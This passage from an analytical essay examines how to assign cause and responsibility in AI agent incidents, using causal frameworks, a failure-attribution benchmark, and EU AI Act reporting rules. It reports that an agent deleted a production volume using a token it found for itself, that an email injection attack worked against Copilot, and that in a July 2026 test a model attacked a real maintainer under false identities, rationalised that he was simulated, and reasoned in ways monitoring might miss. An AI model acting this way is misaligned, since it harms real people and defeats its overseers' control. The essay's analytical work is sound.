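Ezell and colleagues propose a more detailed scheme, based on methods for investigating human error in industries such as aviation. They sort causes into three groups. System factors come from how companies built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available at the time. Cognitive errors are visible failures in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did.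 The term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

The PocketOS deletion fits this scheme fairly well up to the moment of the command. Training that made the model too ready to guess would be a system factor, as would any failure by Cursor's scaffolding to stop a destructive command. The token's broad permissions are a contextual factor, which Ezell and colleagues call excessive tool access. The agent made an error of understanding when it assumed, from too little information, that the deletion would affect only staging. There was no error of execution, because the command did what Railway's guide described.

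Railway's missing delay is harder to classify. The framework covers tools that malfunction, have security flaws or do things an agent cannot monitor properly, but a tool that works as designed and whose actions cannot be undone fits none of these categories neatly. Even excessive access, which Ezell and colleagues discuss in their main text, is missing from the longer checklist in their appendix. The framework has no category for the lack of a recent separate backup, because it deals mainly with what leads to an incident rather than what limits the damage.

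Ezell and colleagues could have kept a category for such omissions. They based their approach partly on the aviation industry's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which has four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. They mention organisational practices as part of the chain of causes in human accidents, but give them no category of their own. As a result, Railway's design decisions and PocketOS's careless storage of the token would both appear as features of the agent's context, as if no one were responsible for them.

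The table compares the three schemes with a statement of the kind the NTSB writes.

| Scheme | Names the missing safeguards? | Names who controlled them? | Considers what would have happened with them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB-style statement | Yes, as contributing factors | Usually | Often, through its recommendations |
| AI Incident Database | Mentions the broad token in its summary but has no field for it | Names developers and deployers, but Railway only through its API | No |
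| OECD monitor | No | No | No |
| Ezell and colleagues | Excessive access and weak checks inside the agent, but not the backup | Only indirectly | Supports tests of the agent by preserving what they need |

Ezell and colleagues help a court most with the last entry. They want companies to keep complete activity logs, the exact version of the model, its settings and a record of how the agent gained access to each tool. The access record would show whether a user supplied a password or the agent found one. They also want companies to give investigators secure access to rerun the system. In 2025, by their account, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage at all. A rental firm that took two months to find a lawyer might therefore have no records left to examine.

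In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. In a case study of this flaw, Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's defences had failed to filter the email. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the email's hidden instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway, two problems that need different fixes.

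### Searching a log for the decisive error

Logs of agents' work can be too long for people to read, so researchers have tried to automate the search for causes of failures. The best-known test of such methods is Who&When, a benchmark for systems where several AI agents work together, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). A method receives the log of a failed task and must identify the agent responsible and the step where that agent went wrong.

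Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error with a but-for test. An agent's action qualifies if the task failed but would have succeeded had someone replaced that one action with a correct one. If several actions qualify, the earliest is the decisive error.

Their dataset has 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. The best method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5 percent of the time, and the best for identifying the exact step was right only 14.2 percent of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Later methods did better. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) had a model reason explicitly about how the task would have gone after a correction, and found the right step in 47 percent of the failures in one part of the dataset and 29 percent in the other. *AgenTracer* (2025) used failures generated by replaying logs and inserting faults to train a small model that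 beat much larger general-purpose models. Today's models are stronger than any of those and presumably do better.

But these methods would not find a missing safeguard even if they were more accurate. The PocketOS case involved only one agent, so the only question is when it went wrong. The agent encountered a credential mismatch, decided to delete a volume, searched for a token and sent the command. Correcting any of the last three steps would have saved the data, so the earliest of them, the decision to delete the volume, is the decisive error. The methods can only identify steps in the log, and Railway's decision not to protect its API is not one of them.

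The worked example shows that a better method would not remove this limit, because the log lacks the necessary information. Suppose two companies' agents delete their databases in the same way, with identical logs up to and including the deletion. One company has a good backup and loses $20,000, while the other has none and loses $200,000. A method that uses only those logs must produce the same result for both, so it cannot identify the cause of the extra $180,000.

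Reason's critics complained that his model lets an investigator trace any accident to a manager. Log-based attribution has the opposite bias, because an investigator who searches through agents' actions can nearly always find something an agent could have done better and blame the agent for it.

An investigator could correct this by adding other records and allowing changes to the safeguards as well as to the agent's actions. Sidhu and colleagues list the kinds of records needed, including documented safeguards, design changes after release, and who had authority to approve what. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of the incidents, so even discovering a failure often depends on something outside the logs.

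### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Companies can mostly choose whether to disclose an agent's mistake, but the European Union's AI Act will make some reports compulsory. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the reporting deadlines under Article 73 as two days for critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise.

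The word "indirectly" is included because people often act between an AI system's mistake and the harm. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gives the example of a doctor who relies on a system's misreading of a medical scan and chooses the wrong treatment, which harms the patient. Even though the doctor made the decision, the provider must report the incident if there is a reasonable likelihood that the system's mistake led to the harm.

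Missing safeguards do not remove the duty to report an incident. Suppose an agent that dispatches ambulances deletes the list of waiting calls, the ambulance service has no backup, and a caller dies. The agent's error led to the death, at least indirectly, even if the service should have had a backup. This test is broader than the one a court would use to award damages. The broader test is reasonable because a report costs a company far less than a judgment, and an unnecessary report does little harm.

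The Act places the duty to report mainly on the provider of the AI system, and a deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities. The cloud host that stored the calls has no such duty, which is a weakness because it may be the only company that can explain why nobody could restore them. The Act also has no equivalent of Section 1154(b), so a provider has to expect claimants to try to obtain whatever it writes.

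Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules on high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so providers will have little to report under it until those rules apply.

A separate reporting duty has applied since August 2025 to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the EU's code of practice for these companies, which called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis describing the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". Under that wording, Anthropic would have to explain why its model sent a delete command, but the wording would not obviously lead anyone to ask why the command destroyed the backups.

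The PocketOS deletion would not have triggered Article 73 even if the rules had been in force. Coding agents are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and a regulator might not regard lost bookings as serious harm to property.

### Two investigations of the July 2026 test

One of the most closely studied agent incidents of 2026 would probably not have been reportable either. The EU's definition requires actual harm, and nobody found any. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents, but it covers deception only when a model uses it against its own developer's controls, and in this case the model deceived strangers.

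The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, disclosed the incident voluntarily. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. The challenge took place on a simulated network, but the agents could also reach the real internet. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was the agent in nine of those runs. In the worst run, it submitted harmful code to a real software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer refused.

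Anthropic was again the developer. AISI was the deployer and also controlled the test environment, so it held most of the safeguards that had been split among Railway, Cursor and PocketOS. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists Anthropic and AISI in those roles. It also lists software developers and GitHub users as harmed, although the accompanying summary reports no real-world harm.

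In its August account, AISI blamed both the agent and its own test. The agent had pursued its goal persistently and found unintended routes. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection and turned off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the models' full capabilities. It had not told the agent to avoid real targets, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Some runs also contained a configuration error that made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means. AISI admitted it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved. The programmer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions.

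In the October investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined only why the model acted as it did, not the security of the test. They concluded that it had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it continue. Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was a simulated character, but its reasons were poor. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was staged, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the view that the target was not real.

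A model's written reasoning can also mislead investigators who rely on logs. An investigator who believed the reasoning here would record the incident as an honest mistake about who was real. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, in a separate incident, Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, states that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the filters Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic nonetheless judged the model's behaviour severe and found both overreach and dishonesty.

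Järviniemi and colleagues tested their explanation by replaying the incident. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary so that the model can keep working. The researchers took the summary from just before a key event, edited it, and let the model continue with simulated tools that could not reach anyone. They first removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

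With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every one of the 25 runs. Most other models in the comparison showed a similar gap between answers and actions, although for some the gap nearly vanished when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

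In a further 25 runs, the researchers kept the 16 clarifications and added a section headed with an instruction not to attack. Mythos 5 continued in three of these runs, compared with all 25 runs without the instruction. The researchers fairly treat the three as a worrying sign about the model, but the comparison also suggests that the instruction would have prevented at least 88 percent of the attacks. If that result carries over to the original test, AISI's failure to give such an instruction was probably a but-for cause of the attack. The comparison is imperfect because the replay placed the instruction immediately before the harmful step, whereas a tester would normally give it at the start of a task that might last for hours.

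The replays could not settle how much of the responsibility belonged to the test's design, because the researchers left most of the design unchanged.

| Cause | Who controlled it | Result in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| The model disregarded evidence that the target was real | Anthropic | 16 clarifications stopped none of 25 runs |
| No instruction to leave real targets alone | AISI | An explicit instruction stopped 22 of 25 runs |
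| Open internet access | AISI | Not tested |
| Filters against misuse turned off | AISI, as a trusted tester | Not tested |
| No monitoring designed for the test | AISI | Not tested |
| Challenge misconfigured in some runs | AISI | Not tested |

If AISI had restricted the internet connection to what the task required, the model could not have reached the maintainer, whatever it believed about him. This is clear without a replay. A replay would help more in assessing the filters and the monitoring, which might or might not have stopped the attack in time. In the post that accompanied its October investigation, AISI (2026) accepts that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

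The researchers also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver harmful code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in none. These results make it hard to call the July incident a fluke of one badly designed test. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, and the newer Claude models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models are safer or merely better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra's results are hard to interpret for a different reason, because it described its tools' results as fabricated in 89 percent of runs.

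XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how to explain the newer models' behaviour, and describes the choice as between improved training and awareness of being tested. The first explanation would suit Anthropic, which sells those models. A court would face the same dispute if a developer or claimant offered a later model's good behaviour as proof that a safer design had been possible.

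AISI and Anthropic were each investigating an incident in which they had a part, and they shared findings as they worked. AISI has also given the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review. Even so, both organisations were more critical of themselves than Amazon was over Kiro or Railway was over the PocketOS deletion. AISI listed the faults in its own test, and Anthropic published a damaging account of its own model. This carried little legal risk, because the reviewer had refused the code and nobody had a loss to claim for. Their openness gives some support to keeping safety findings out of damages suits, although both also had reputations for openness to protect.
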